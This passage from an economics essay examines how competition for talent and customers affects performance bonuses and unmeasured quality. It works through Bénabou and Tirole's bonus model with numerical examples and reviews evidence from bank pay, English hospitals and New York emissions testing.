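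It is also unclear whether the reform in Quebec was worth the money. The average income of the doctors who switched rose by about 12 per cent, from roughly 179,000 to 201,000 Canadian dollars, while that of the others rose by less than 1 per cent. The province paid more and got fewer billable services, which lasted somewhat longer, and a little more teaching. The value of the change depends on how the extra time affected patients.

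A few studies report what the employer gained. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Manthei and Sliwka at a retail bank, where using objective performance measures raised profits even though the job had several tasks. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation in a Multi-tasking Environment*, Hu, Gall and Vlassopoulos (2020) studied a scheme involving foremen and their teams. The group members raised team productivity by 5 per cent, and the scheme was profitable for the firm. The foremen worked longer hours, but their own productivity did not change significantly.

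Profit is a better measure than output because it can reflect damage that output figures miss. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* gives the example of salespeople who are rewarded for sales and free to offer discounts, so they can sell more while the firm earns less. But profit does not include the workers' fatigue or the risk to their income, which count in the joint surplus that the 1991 advice is about.

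If the foremen in Hu and colleagues' study disliked the longer hours, the joint gain was smaller than the firm's profit. In Fujian, the flat-wage workers sped up a great deal and earned well for it, but nobody asked how much of the bonus merely compensated them for a more tiring day. Without that figure, the experiments can show that bonuses draw effort away from work nobody can trace, but not that the bonuses were too high.

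## Does competition for skilled staff push bonuses too high?

In the 1991 model, a firm that has to match a rival's offer raises the salary and keeps the bonus rate the same. Bénabou and Tirole showed in *Bonus Culture* (2016) that this changes if some workers are more talented than others and firms can't tell which. Firms then use high bonuses to attract talented workers, and competition pushes those workers' bonuses above the efficient rate.

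### If firms could see talent

Each worker in the model puts effort *a* into an unmeasured task, such as avoiding hidden risks or helping colleagues, and effort *b* into a measured task, such as selling or trading. A unit of *a* is worth *A* to the firm, and a unit of *b* is worth *B*. The worker also has some talent *θ* for the measured task, which adds to the result without any effort. The firm sees only the total, *θ* + *b*, and pays a salary *β* plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of that total. The job is then worth

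*va* + *α*(*θ* + *b*) + *β* − *C*(*a*, *b*)

to the worker, where *v* is the intrinsic motivation for each unit of the unmeasured task. This version contains no luck, so risk plays no part, and the tasks are substitutes.

Talent adds the same amount to output however hard the worker tries. Talented and less talented workers therefore respond to a bonus in the same way, and the same bonus rate is efficient for both. If firms could see talent, they would pay everyone that rate and compete for talented workers through salaries.

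Suppose the cost of effort is ½*a*² + ½*b*² + ½*ab*, *A* and *B* are both 1, and *v* is 0.5. Each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, so the efficient bonus rate is 0.5, at which every worker puts 0.33 units of effort into each task. Let one unit be worth 100,000 dollars a year. Seventy per cent of workers have talent worth 50,000 dollars a year, and the other 30 per cent have talent worth 70,000. Only the gap of 20,000 dollars, or 0.2 units, affects the bonus rates.

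If firms could see each worker's talent and competed until they made no profit, they would pay a salary of $75,000 to a less talented worker and $85,000 to a talented one. Each worker would also keep half of their measured output, bringing their total pay to about $117,000 and $137,000 respectively.

### How firms outbid each other

A talented worker produces 20,000 dollars more than a less talented one. A bonus rate of 0.5 pays her only half of that, so her salary has to be 10,000 dollars higher to cover the rest. When talent is hidden, a less talented worker can collect the higher salary by claiming to be talented. If there were no unmeasured task to protect, the efficient bonus rate would be 1. The bonus would then pay for her talent in full, everyone would have the same salary, and nobody would gain by pretending.

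Suppose firms respond by offering everyone the same contract, with a bonus rate of 0.5 and a salary of 78,000 dollars. They earn 7,000 dollars on each talented worker and lose 3,000 on each of the others, so they break even.

Now one firm offers a bonus rate of 0.6 and a salary of 68,000 dollars. A talented worker who moves there is 1,000 dollars a year better off, after allowing for her extra effort. A less talented worker would be 1,000 dollars worse off, because he produces less and so earns a smaller bonus. So only the talented workers move, and the firm earns about 5,300 dollars on each of them. Its rivals keep the less talented workers and lose 3,000 dollars on each.

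The new contract reduces the joint surplus by about 670 dollars per talented worker, because she now does too much measured work and too little unmeasured work. The firm still gains, because it takes the 7,000 dollars that its rival was earning on her. Bénabou and Tirole's argument centres on this externality. A firm that raises its bonus ignores the damage to its rivals' workforces, and the rivals must then distort their own contracts to keep their best people.

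The bidding stops when a less talented worker would gain nothing by taking the talented workers' contract. If *w*(*α*) is the joint surplus at a given bonus rate, leaving talent aside, and Δ*θ* is the talent gap, this happens when

*w*(0.5) − *w*(*α*) = (*B* − *α*)Δ*θ*.

The left side is the surplus lost to the excessive bonus, which reduces what the firm can pay out. The right side is the part of the talent gap that the bonus leaves unpaid, which an imitator could collect through the salary. In the example, the equation becomes (*α* − 0.5)²/1.5 = 0.2(1 − *α*), so *α* is about 0.77. Less talented workers keep the efficient rate of 0.5.

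At a bonus rate of 0.77, a talented worker cuts her effort on the unmeasured task from 0.33 to 0.16 and raises her effort on the measured one from 0.33 to 0.69. Her salary is 48,000 dollars, and her total pay is about 154,000. That is almost 18,000 more than she would earn if firms could see her talent, but she is 4,700 dollars worse off because she works harder and does less of the work she enjoys. Firms make no profit in either case, so the talented workers bear the whole loss.

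The firm's total output, counting both tasks, does not fall in this example. A talented worker's output rises from 137,000 dollars to about 154,000. With quadratic effort costs, total output always rises with the bonus as long as the efficient bonus is positive. The loss arises because the extra output is worth less than the effort needed to produce it. Bénabou and Tirole also wanted to explain why firms with large bonuses suffered trading losses and fines. To produce that result, each extra unit of measured work would have to displace more unmeasured work as the bonus rises. The neglected work may also matter to people outside the firm, such as the taxpayers who rescue a bank. Bénabou and Tirole left these effects out of their main results and noted that including them would strengthen the case against high bonuses.

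### Competition compared with a single employer

A single employer who can't see talent sets the bonus for less talented workers too low. It wants to pay talented workers no more than it takes to keep them, but they can pretend to be less talented by taking the contract meant for less talented workers. A talented worker who does this collects that contract's bonus on her extra 0.2 units of output. The employer weakens the bonus in that contract to make pretending less attractive, and leaves the talented workers' rate at the efficient level.

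| | Talent visible | Talent hidden, firms compete | Talent hidden, one employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus rate, less talented | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Bonus rate, talented | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Unmeasured effort, less talented | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Unmeasured effort, talented | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Surplus lost, averaged over all workers | 0 | 1,400 dollars | 190 dollars |

In this example, the loss under competition is 1,400 dollars, about seven times the loss under a single employer but only about 1 per cent of the joint surplus. A single employer would keep far more of that surplus. If workers could get the equivalent of 100,000 dollars elsewhere, a single employer would leave the less talented with 100,000 and the talented with about 109,000. Under competition, the less talented get 117,000 and the talented get 132,000. When Bénabou and Tirole conclude that competition does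 more harm, they mean that it reduces the total surplus more, even though workers are better off.

For quadratic costs they worked out exactly when this happens. Let *γ* be the strength of the competition between tasks (½ in the example), and let *q* be the share of talented workers divided by the share of less talented ones. Competition loses more than a single employer does if

*q*/2 + √*q* < (*γ*/(1 − *γ*²)) × (*A*/Δ*θ*).

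In the example, the left side is 0.87 and the right side is 3.33, so the condition holds easily. The talent gap would have to be about 0.77 units, rather than 0.2, to reverse the ranking. Competition is more likely to be the worse of the two when the unmeasured task is valuable, the tasks compete closely for effort and talented workers are rare.

A small talent gap favors a single employer over competition. A single employer weighs the surplus it destroys against the pay it saves, so it barely distorts the bonus when there is little pay to save. Competing firms have to deter less talented workers from taking contracts meant for talented ones, however much surplus that destroys. If talented workers are a tenth of the workforce and the gap is only 0.02 units, a single employer sets a rate of 0.498 for the less talented, while competition still pushes the talented workers' rate up to 0.61.

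*Costly Multidimensional Screening (2021)* finds a similar reversal in a model where a firm can ask applicants for costly credentials. Screening means offering contracts or setting requirements that lead workers of different ability to choose differently. Costly screening can appear when several firms compete, because competition gives workers better outside offers and firms must then worry about less able applicants imitating more able ones.

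Most labour markets are between these extremes. To study them, Bénabou and Tirole modelled workers spread along a line with a firm at each end, and varied the difficulty of travelling to a firm, which stands for anything that makes it hard to change employers. When moving is very hard, each firm behaves much like a single employer and gives less talented workers too small a bonus for measured output. As moving gets easier, that bonus rises until both groups receive the efficient rate. If moving gets easier still, the talented workers' bonus rises above that rate. Total welfare therefore rises and then falls as competition grows, while firms' profits fall throughout and the gap in well-being between the two groups widens.

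Bénabou and Tirole suggested that many regulated sectors in Europe have too little competition for skilled staff, and that finance in the United States and Britain has too much. They offered this as an interpretation and did not estimate whether any particular industry had too much or too little.

People also have more reason to acquire skills when employers compete to hire them, a benefit of competition that the basic model leaves out. When Bénabou and Tirole added this benefit, the best level of competition rose but was still less than perfect competition.

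New technology can make the distortion worse. If it raises the talented workers' advantage from 0.2 units to 0.3, competition pushes their bonus rate from 0.77 to 0.80, and about 13 per cent of the extra output is lost because they divide their effort less efficiently.

### Why firms make little use of deferred pay

A bank worried about hidden risks could hold back part of a trader's bonus for several years and pay it only if the trades turn out well. This gives the bank a late and noisy measure of the previously unmeasured task. Bénabou and Tirole extended their model to this case, with workers who dislike risk and do both tasks only for money. They concluded that each firm would like to defer more pay but can't when the others don't.

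The earlier example with two competing tasks, one of them four times as noisy to measure, shows why. Here the task with the better measure stands for this year's results and the other for long-term results. The efficient rates were 0.62 for this year's results and 0.46 for the long-term task. Suppose talented workers are better by 0.2 units at producing this year's results and no better at the long-term task. If firms can't see talent, competition raises the talented workers' rates to 0.83 and 0.52. Their effort rises from 0.51 to 0.76 on this year's results and falls from 0.21 to 0.14 on the long-term task.

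The deferred part of the bonus is stronger than the efficient rate, but the yearly part has grown much more. A firm that offered its talented staff the efficient mix would create a larger surplus to share with them. But less talented workers would want that contract too, because less of its pay would depend on the work they are worse at. A bonus on long-term results does little to deter them, and because those results are noisy, it exposes everyone to more risk.

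Long-term effort falls in this example only because talented workers have little or no advantage in the long-term task. If that advantage were more than 40 per cent of their advantage in yearly results, competition would raise effort on both tasks. A firm that could identify people with good long-term judgement by their long-term results would therefore have a reason to defer more pay, even if rivals were bidding for the same people.

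A Bank of England working paper on pay at six major British banks, reported by Fortune (2022), found some evidence that requirements to defer bonuses had raised bankers' total pay. This fits the idea that staff want compensation for waiting and for the added risk. Because the rules applied to banks generally, the finding can't show how many people a bank would lose if it alone deferred pay.

### Where the argument fails

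The distortion depends on what firms are competing for. Bénabou and Tirole found that when workers are equally talented and differ only in their intrinsic motivation for the unmeasured task, competition leads to efficient bonuses, while a single employer pays less motivated workers too high a bonus.

Their proof for competition appears to contain a slip, but correcting it doesn't support the case for high bonuses. With the costs used above, and leaving talent aside, a firm paying a bonus rate of 0.5 earns $50,000 before salary on a worker whose motivation is 0.5, and $60,000 on one whose motivation is 0.6. If competing firms paid those amounts as salaries and kept the same bonus rate, every worker would claim to be highly motivated. A firm could discourage false claims by pairing the higher salary with a lower bonus rate, because motivated workers do less measured work and so lose less from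 the lower rate. Competition for motivated people would therefore tend to make bonuses too low. In a second version, better colleagues have the same preferences as everyone else but happen to do more good for the firm. No contract can separate them from other workers, and the bonus stays at its efficient level.

The harm also disappears if the tasks are complements, because the efficient bonus is then higher than the value of the measured output alone. That bonus already pays talented workers more than their extra output is worth, so there is no salary premium that other workers might seek. Bénabou and Tirole noted that competition always does better than a single employer in this case.

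Even when tasks compete for effort and firms can't observe talent, the model has a stable outcome only if talented workers are fairly scarce. In the example, they can make up at most about 36 per cent of the workforce. Above that share, a firm could profit by offering talented workers a more sensible bonus and paying the others enough extra salary to keep them from choosing the same contract. But a rival could then lure away the talented workers, whose output was covering the cost of that extra salary, so no set of contracts would last. Bénabou and Tirole set such cases aside.

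A trader's record may eventually reveal her talent, and a rival firm that can interpret the record has no need to screen her with a bonus. Bénabou and Tirole replied to this objection that other employers may find the record hard to interpret, and that a new role often calls for different abilities, so a good trader may make a poor head of a division. Their reply is more convincing for people early in their careers, or about to change roles, than for a chief executive with a decade of published results.

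The model also implies that firms pay talented workers a lower salary than less talented ones, $48,000 compared with $75,000 in the example. A salesperson on commission may well have a lower salary than a colleague in an office job. But in banks and large companies, the people with the biggest bonuses usually have high salaries too. Dividing workers into two types leaves out rank and experience, which raise both salaries and bonuses.

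### Do bonuses attract the talented?

The argument holds only if performance pay changes who works at a firm, and there is good evidence that it can. Edward Lazear found that output per worker among the American windscreen fitters mentioned earlier rose by 44 per cent after their company introduced piece rates. Bénabou and Tirole point out that about half of the increase came from changes in who joined and who left. They also cite a survey of 1,500 sales managers at large American manufacturers, in which more able salespeople were more likely to work for firms with higher incentive rates.

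Neither finding shows that the bonuses were too high. The fitters paid for their own mistakes, so a strong piece rate may have been efficient as well as attractive to fast workers.

### Does competition raise performance pay?

Bénabou and Tirole consider the evidence on this very clear. One of their main sources, Cuñat and Guadalupe's *Executive compensation and competition in the banking and financial sectors* (2008), examines two American deregulations. A 1994 law let banks open branches across state lines, and a 1999 law removed the barriers between commercial banking, insurance and securities firms. Cuñat and Guadalupe compared the pay of top executives in the deregulated sectors with that of executives in other financial or service firms, before and after each change.

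After the 1999 law, the link between an executive's total pay and the firm's value to shareholders became about a quarter stronger relative to other service firms, and the fixed part of pay fell. The model implies this pattern, but about two-fifths of the relative change came from the link weakening at those other firms after 2000. Salary and cash bonuses, taken without stock and options, showed no clear change.

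The 1994 law had the reverse pattern. The link between cash pay and performance strengthened by between a third and two-thirds, depending on how Cuñat and Guadalupe dated the reform. For total pay, the estimated increase in the link was too small to rule out chance in their main comparison. The results for new stock options depended on whether they allowed each sector its own trend over time.

Total pay barely changed after either law, whereas in the model more competition for staff raises it. In *Executive Pay and Performance*, an earlier study of 147 American banks in the 1980s, Hubbard and Palia did find higher pay for chief executives where states allowed interstate banking. They also found a stronger link between pay and performance, and more turnover of chief executives after deregulation.

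A greater difficulty is that these laws increased competition for customers as well as for managers. Cuñat and Guadalupe explained their results without relying on hidden talent. When customers can switch banks more easily, a manager who cuts costs or improves service wins more business, so her effort is worth more and a stronger bonus may be efficient. Their main comparison also follows executives who stayed at the same firm, whose employers presumably knew their abilities fairly well. The results therefore support the claim that competition can strengthen performance pay, but they are weak evidence that hidden talent is the reason.

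Laws on noncompete agreements come closer to isolating the effect of competition for staff. These agreements stop employees from leaving to work for a rival, and American states differ in how readily their courts enforce them. In *Ties that Truly Bind*, Garmaise (2011) found that where enforcement was tougher, executives changed firms less often, earned less and received more of their pay as salary. He also compared firms by how many competitors they had in their own state, according to *Noncompetition Agreements*, his summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The agreements are easiest to enforce within one state, so the law should matter most to firms with many competitors there.

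Both of Garmaise's results on pay fit the model, in which less mobility means lower pay and weaker bonuses for talented workers. But they also fit a simpler explanation. Firms often grant shares that executives forfeit by leaving, and a firm whose executives can't easily leave has less need to grant such shares.

More salary does not necessarily mean weaker incentives overall, either. Feng, De Cesari and Stathopoulos (2023) found that firms widened the pay gaps between executives when tougher noncompete rules restricted mobility. A wider gap makes promotion more valuable, like a larger prize in a tournament. Feng and colleagues suggest that the hope of an outside offer had been motivating these executives, and that firms had to replace that incentive. If so, a study of bonuses alone would miss the stronger promotion incentive that replaced it.

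The most recent test comes from Britain, which in October 2023 removed an EU limit on bankers' bonuses relative to their fixed pay. De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, compared British banks with EU banks, which still faced the limit. Their pay data cover the two years after the change, 2024 and 2025, though some banks, mostly in the EU, had not yet published 2025 figures. Total pay for top managers at British banks rose by about 19 per cent relative to their EU peers. Variable pay rose by 32 per cent, and fixed pay fell by 15 per cent. Below senior management, total pay rose only modestly, and the split between fixed and variable pay did not change significantly.

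Supporters of the change argued that freer pay would help banks attract talent and make them more valuable. De Angelis and colleagues found no significant rise in the banks' share values and a fall in their return on equity. They attribute this to banks bidding up one another's pay costs. They doubt that powerful executives raising their own pay would explain the fall in fixed pay or the increases for managers well below the top.

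These results fit Bénabou and Tirole's account, in which firms that compete hard gain nothing from stronger bonuses. But they also fit other theories of competition for bankers, which predict higher pay without relying on hidden talent. For top managers, the ratio of variable to fixed pay rose almost twice as much at banks that had relied heavily on bonuses before the limit was introduced a decade earlier. De Angelis and colleagues take this as a sign of a lasting bonus culture at particular banks, which is a different explanation from pressure that affects all banks equally.

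### Does unmeasured work suffer?

None of these studies of pay measured how much care executives took over unmeasured work. For evidence of that, Bénabou and Tirole relied on testimony and signs of misconduct. Sandy Weill, the former head of Citigroup, told the American inquiry into the financial crisis that if a bank did not match its rivals' pay, "the people are going to leave my place". He added that managing risk became less important at many companies. His account matches the model closely, but he had an obvious reason to blame the market for his bank's pay policy.

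Bénabou and Tirole also cite a law firm's surveys of American and British financial staff. In 2013, 24 per cent of respondents thought it likely that people at their company had acted illegally or unethically, up from 10 per cent the year before. Competition for talent can't have changed that much in a year. Recent scandals or a different mix of respondents seem more likely explanations. Younger staff were about twice as likely as veterans to give cynical answers, which Bénabou and Tirole read as a lasting change of culture. The same gap would appear if cynical people tended to leave the industry early, or if people became less cynical with age.

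One study of corporate fraud estimated that a typical listed American company had a 14.5 per cent chance of committing fraud in any given year. The rate rose sharply between 1996 and 2002 and then declined when the internet bubble burst. This pattern fits the rise and fall of the stock market better than it fits a steady increase in competition for managers.

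## Do customers reward a firm for quality they cannot measure?

Customers are in much the same position as the employer in the 1991 model. They can compare part of what a firm offers, such as price or waiting time, but have to guess at the rest. A firm that puts effort into the rest may lose sales to a rival that works only on what customers can compare. This pressure would exist even if all workers were equally talented, so it is separate from the bidding for talent in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

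### Two firms and one metric

In an invented example, two firms share a market worth 100. Each has one unit of effort to divide between measured quality, which customers can see in a published metric, and unmeasured quality. Both firms start by splitting their effort equally, so each has half the market. A firm that leads its rival by one unit of measured quality gains 20 per cent of the market. A one-unit lead in unmeasured quality gains only 5 per cent, because few customers notice it.

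Neglecting unmeasured quality also costs a firm money later, through repairs, refunds and customers who don't come back. A firm avoids this cost if it puts half a unit of effort into unmeasured quality. It loses *c* for each unit of effort below that level, so full neglect costs it 0.5*c*.

Suppose one firm puts all its effort into the metric while its rival stays at half and half. It now leads by half a unit in measured quality and trails by half a unit in unmeasured quality. Its market share rises by

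0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075,

which is worth 7.5. The switch pays if 0.5*c* is less than 7.5, meaning that *c* is below 15. If both firms switch, neither has a lead, so they split the market equally again and both bear the delayed cost. The table shows what a firm earns when *c* is 10.

| | Rival stays at half and half | Rival switches to the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays at half and half | 50 | 42.5 |
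| Firm switches to the metric | 52.5 | 45 |

Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 2.5 more by switching, so both switch and each earns 45 instead of 50. If *c* were 20, switching would gain 7.5 and cost 10, and both firms would keep looking after unmeasured quality without any agreement. In practice, a firm would switch by giving its staff a strong bonus on the metric. When *c* is below 15, a firm that keeps its bonuses weak loses sales.

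The threshold of 15 is the value of the market times the gap between the two responses, 100 × (0.2 − 0.05). Restraint can last even if customers see unmeasured quality imperfectly. If a one-unit lead in unmeasured quality gained 15 per cent of the market instead of 5, restraint would be stable at any *c* above 5. But *c* includes only the costs the firm itself bears. With the threshold at 15, if half of the damage falls on other people, the total damage must exceed 30 per unit before the firm holds back.

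### Repeat business

For many firms, the main delayed consequence of neglecting quality is losing repeat business. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* builds on an argument by the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler that the prospect of this loss can lead firms to maintain quality that buyers can't see in advance, provided the price is far enough above cost.

Suppose servicing a car properly costs a garage 100 dollars and servicing it badly costs 80, and the customer discovers the difference only afterwards. By skimping, the garage saves 20 dollars once but loses the profit on all of that customer's later visits. If the customer would return every year and the garage discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, a profit of 2 dollars a visit is enough to deter skimping. The profit must be about 32 dollars a visit if the customer would return only every ten years.

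Competition on price can therefore weaken a firm's reason to be honest. A garage that charges exactly what a proper service costs would make no profit on the next visit, so it loses nothing if the customer goes elsewhere. In the two-firm example, *c* would then be close to zero unless neglect harmed the firm in some other way.

### When clearer prices make quality worse

Better information can also do harm if it covers only measured quality. Suppose *c* is 20, so that both firms in the example hold back. A comparison website then makes the metric easier to read, and a one-unit lead in measured quality now gains 30 per cent of the market. The threshold rises to 25, above *c*, so both firms stop holding back and each is 10 worse off. Customers also lose whatever the unmeasured quality was worth to them.

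Dranove and Satterthwaite (1992), in *Monopolistic Competition When Price and Quality are Imperfectly Observable*, found this effect in a fuller model, in which customers also compare prices. Many manufacturers each choose a price and a level of quality. Shoppers visit sellers one at a time, at some cost per visit, and stop when another visit no longer seems worthwhile. They observe both price and quality imperfectly, and their tastes differ.

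Shoppers may end up better or worse off when they can see prices more accurately. They are worse off when price competition becomes so intense, relative to competition on quality, that firms choose what Dranove and Satterthwaite call "severely suboptimal levels of quality". More accurate information about quality can also raise or lower welfare, so publishing more information about prices and quality does not necessarily help.

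An employer who understands the multitask problem can keep a bonus low even when the measure behind it improves, but customers can't make that choice as a group. When prices become easier to compare, each customer sensibly gives them more attention, and together customers increase firms' reward for cutting prices.

### Owners who set pay with rivals in mind

Owners may also set a manager's pay to influence a rival. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies a market in which the owners of a few firms write contracts with their managers, who then compete with one another.

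In a simple version, two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 a unit, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If both owners pay their managers on profit, each firm makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each firm earns 400. Now suppose one owner bases 30 per cent of the manager's pay on revenue and 70 per cent on profit. This manager gives less weight to costs, so wants to produce more. The rival's manager expects the price to drop and cuts output to 16 units. The first firm sells 28 units and earns 448, while the rival earns 256.

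The second owner can copy the contract. Each firm then makes 24 units, the price falls to 52, and each earns 288. If one owner went back to paying on profit alone, that firm would earn only 256. Each manager now has more incentive to sell than the firm's own profit justifies, and both owners would be better off if neither had adopted the contract.

This model has no unmeasured task, and customers gain from the lower price. It is relevant because rivals can push a firm to overpay for a visible result even when the firm knows exactly how talented its managers are. If chasing sales also takes managers away from unmeasured work, that loss adds to the overpayment.

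The result reverses when firms sell different products and compete on price. Fershtman and Judd found that owners then weaken managers' incentives, rewarding them by less than the marginal profit. A manager who is less eager to sell keeps the price up, which encourages the rival to keep its price up too.

A contract can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it. Bloomfield, in research at the University of Chicago, found signs that firms adjust their production when rivals disclose that they pay chief executives on revenue, but no similar signs when rivals keep such contracts private. In an earlier study, *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, Chopin estimated how managers' pay depended on sales and profits, and the results did not confirm the theory's predictions.

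### Shorter waits and more deaths

The clearest evidence on neglected quality comes from English hospitals. In 1991 the government created an "internal market" in the National Health Service. Hospitals began to compete, mainly on price, for contracts from local health authorities, which had very little information about the quality of care. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it.

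In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) used this rise and fall. They compared hospitals that had many rivals within 30 minutes' drive to hospitals that had few, both during the years of competition and afterwards. A lasting difference between cities and the countryside would have shown up in both periods, so it could not be mistaken for an effect of competition.

The measure of quality was the death rate among patients admitted with a heart attack. Hospitals don't compete for these patients, because ambulances generally take them to the nearest suitable hospital. The death rates became public only in 1999, after the internal market had ended. Emergency heart care was therefore a good example of an unmeasured task, although researchers could measure its quality later.

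Where competition was stronger, hospitals admitted more patients for planned treatment and shortened waiting times, but more of their heart-attack patients died. According to Propper and colleagues, the gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition peaked. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outweighed the gain from better technology, which Hospital Healthcare put at 7 per cent.

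This is close to what multitask theory predicts for a hospital whose buyers respond to waiting times but can't see death rates. It does not prove that care became worse overall. In their 2003 working paper, Propper and colleagues acknowledged that hospitals might have improved the services they competed on, perhaps by enough to outweigh the harm to emergency patients.

Other research makes it surprising that the internal market would have caused so many deaths. *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* (Bevan and Skellern, 2011) reviews studies of how managers, doctors and health authorities behaved in that market. Those studies generally concluded that the market had changed little because its incentives were weak. Hospitals, for example, could not keep a surplus.

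### The same hospitals with fixed prices

A later government brought competition back with fixed prices. From 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose from several hospitals, and the hospital they chose received a price set by the government, so hospitals could no longer win business by being cheaper.

Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, followed 433,325 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. Before the reform, death rates fell at about the same speed regardless of how much competition an area had. From mid-2006, they fell about 0.31 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation increase in competition, which is roughly the difference between having two equal-sized hospitals to choose from and having three and a half. The average death rate over the period was 13.8 per cent, so the effect was large enough to matter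 after a few years.

Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, reached a similar result with data from 162 hospitals. Before the reform, death rates from heart attacks and from all causes were higher where hospitals had more rivals, and afterwards they were lower. Patients in competitive areas also went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. Bevan and Skellern report an estimated benefit of about 4,800 years of life saved each year.

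Fixed prices might matter because price competition can remove a hospital's incentive to improve care. Suppose a hospital makes 200 pounds on each patient and could hire another specialist for 40,000 pounds a year. If patients have nowhere else to go, better care might attract only 100 more of them a year, worth 20,000 pounds, so the hospital does not hire. If there are rivals nearby, the same improvement might attract 300 more patients, worth 60,000 pounds, so the hospital hires. But if competition also lowers the price until the hospital makes only 100 pounds on each patient, those 300 patients are worth 30,000 pounds, less than the specialist's salary, and the hospital does not hire.

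More competition makes patients more responsive to quality, but when prices are not fixed it also lowers the profit on each patient. Gaynor and colleagues note that theory therefore gives no general prediction for quality in such markets. When the price is fixed above the cost of treatment, theory predicts that competition raises quality. Cooper and colleagues cite a study of Californian hospitals in which competition raised heart-attack deaths despite fixed prices. The study attributed this to Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, which paid too little for heart-attack treatment.

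This arithmetic covers planned operations, for which patients could choose a hospital, but it doesn't explain why emergency heart patients benefited. Cooper and colleagues suggest that competition improved management throughout the hospital. They cite work by Bloom and others, who found that English hospitals with more rivals had better management, and that fewer heart-attack patients died in better-managed hospitals. If so, planned and emergency care would be complements in the terms of the 1991 model, since good management makes both easier.

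Bevan and Skellern thought it equally plausible that managers would divert their attention from emergency care to planned operations. They also pointed out that neither study measured the quality of planned operations. When they compared hospitals' overall death rates with patients' reports on hernia repairs and hip replacements, they found no significant relation. They considered the key finding to be that choice of hospital for planned surgery did not reduce quality elsewhere in the hospital. This result is more useful for the multitask question, because the 1990s market seemed to have harmed emergency care.

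A national programme for heart disease could also have caused some of the improvement. Gaynor and colleagues added measures of heart treatment to their analysis to account for this, and the estimated benefit of competition rose. One of the main treatments had spread mostly in rural areas, where there was little competition.

### Cars that should have failed

Fixed prices don't always lead firms to compete on something useful. New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, and private garages do most of the testing. The state fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests by 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010.

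Motorists want their cars to pass the test. When a garage failed a car, the owner was 11 per cent less likely to return the next year. The garage could then lose far more than the test fee, because it could also lose the owner's servicing and repair work. For a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, that work cost the owner more than 2,200 dollars a year.

The share of cars that passed rose by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so one more competitor led a garage to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

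Several comparisons make it unlikely that pass rates were higher in areas with more garages simply because the cars there were cleaner. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more garages nearby. Newly opened garages, which needed customers most, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than others to switch garages, and competition did not raise the pass rate for their cars.

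The most telling comparison is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but some sensors then read "not ready" until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two such sensors on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, so cheating was easier on the older ones. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on newer cars.

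Each additional competitor has a small effect. Earlier studies, based on an older test that was easier to manipulate, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. Most of that cheating can't be due to one more garage nearby. But a garage with no neighbour within two city blocks still has rivals further away, so the comparison probably understates the total effect of competition.

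The inspectors earned almost all their pay as hourly wages, and undercover operations seldom found bribes. These weak incentives did not protect careful testing, contrary to what the 1991 model would suggest, because the garage had a strong incentive to please customers and could tell its inspectors what it wanted. An employer can keep bonuses weak and still pass market pressure on to workers in other ways.

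### Why competition helped in one case and harmed in the others

| | English hospitals, 1990s | English hospitals after 2006 | New York emissions tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Negotiated | Fixed | Fixed |
| What the chooser could judge | Price and waiting time | Waiting time and some signs of quality | Whether the car passed |
| Who suffers from neglect | Patients | Patients | Everyone who breathes the air |
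| Effect of more competition | Shorter waits, more heart-attack deaths | Fewer deaths | More polluting cars passed |

The Nuffield Trust's *Competition* calls fixed prices the big difference between the two hospital markets, and notes that American research suggests the same. But the government changed other things too. It published waiting times and other results, and sent inspectors. From 2007, a public website listed hospitals' death rates, so emergency care was now partly measured. Funding grew by about 5 per cent a year, and the best hospitals could keep their surpluses. Comparing the two eras can't show how much of the improvement came from fixed prices.

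It is also uncertain how well patients could judge quality. Angle Journal's *On the benefits of competition in healthcare* (2012) reports that hospitals with better ratings before the reform attracted more patients after it, some from further away. Yet Bevan and Skellern cite evidence that patients made little use of the published figures and relied on their own experience and their family doctor. Cooper and colleagues think family doctors can partly make up for what patients don't know. A patient may need a new hip only once, but a doctor refers many such patients and learns how they fared. A hospital that treats one of them badly can therefore lose later referrals, much like the garage whose customers return every year. Bevan and Skellern are less hopeful, because the doctors had no reliable figures either.

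The emissions tests differ more fundamentally from both hospital markets, because giving motorists more information about how strictly garages test would probably make the problem worse. Better information helps in the hospital markets because patients would want to avoid poor care. A motorist who hears that a garage passes dirty cars has a reason to go there, since the damage falls on other people. The state can fine garages and suspend their licences, but *c* stays low unless it catches enough offenders.

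Competition can also raise *c*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study in which competition deterred corporate misconduct. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their product markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only if they faced competitive pressure. Customers can punish a firm more easily when they can buy from another one. Firms under competitive pressure also tended to spend more on safety and had lower injury rates.

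In the two-firm example, easier switching increases the reward for a better metric. It also increases the penalty for neglecting unmeasured quality, unless customers never discover the neglect, discover it too late, or don't care because it harms only strangers.

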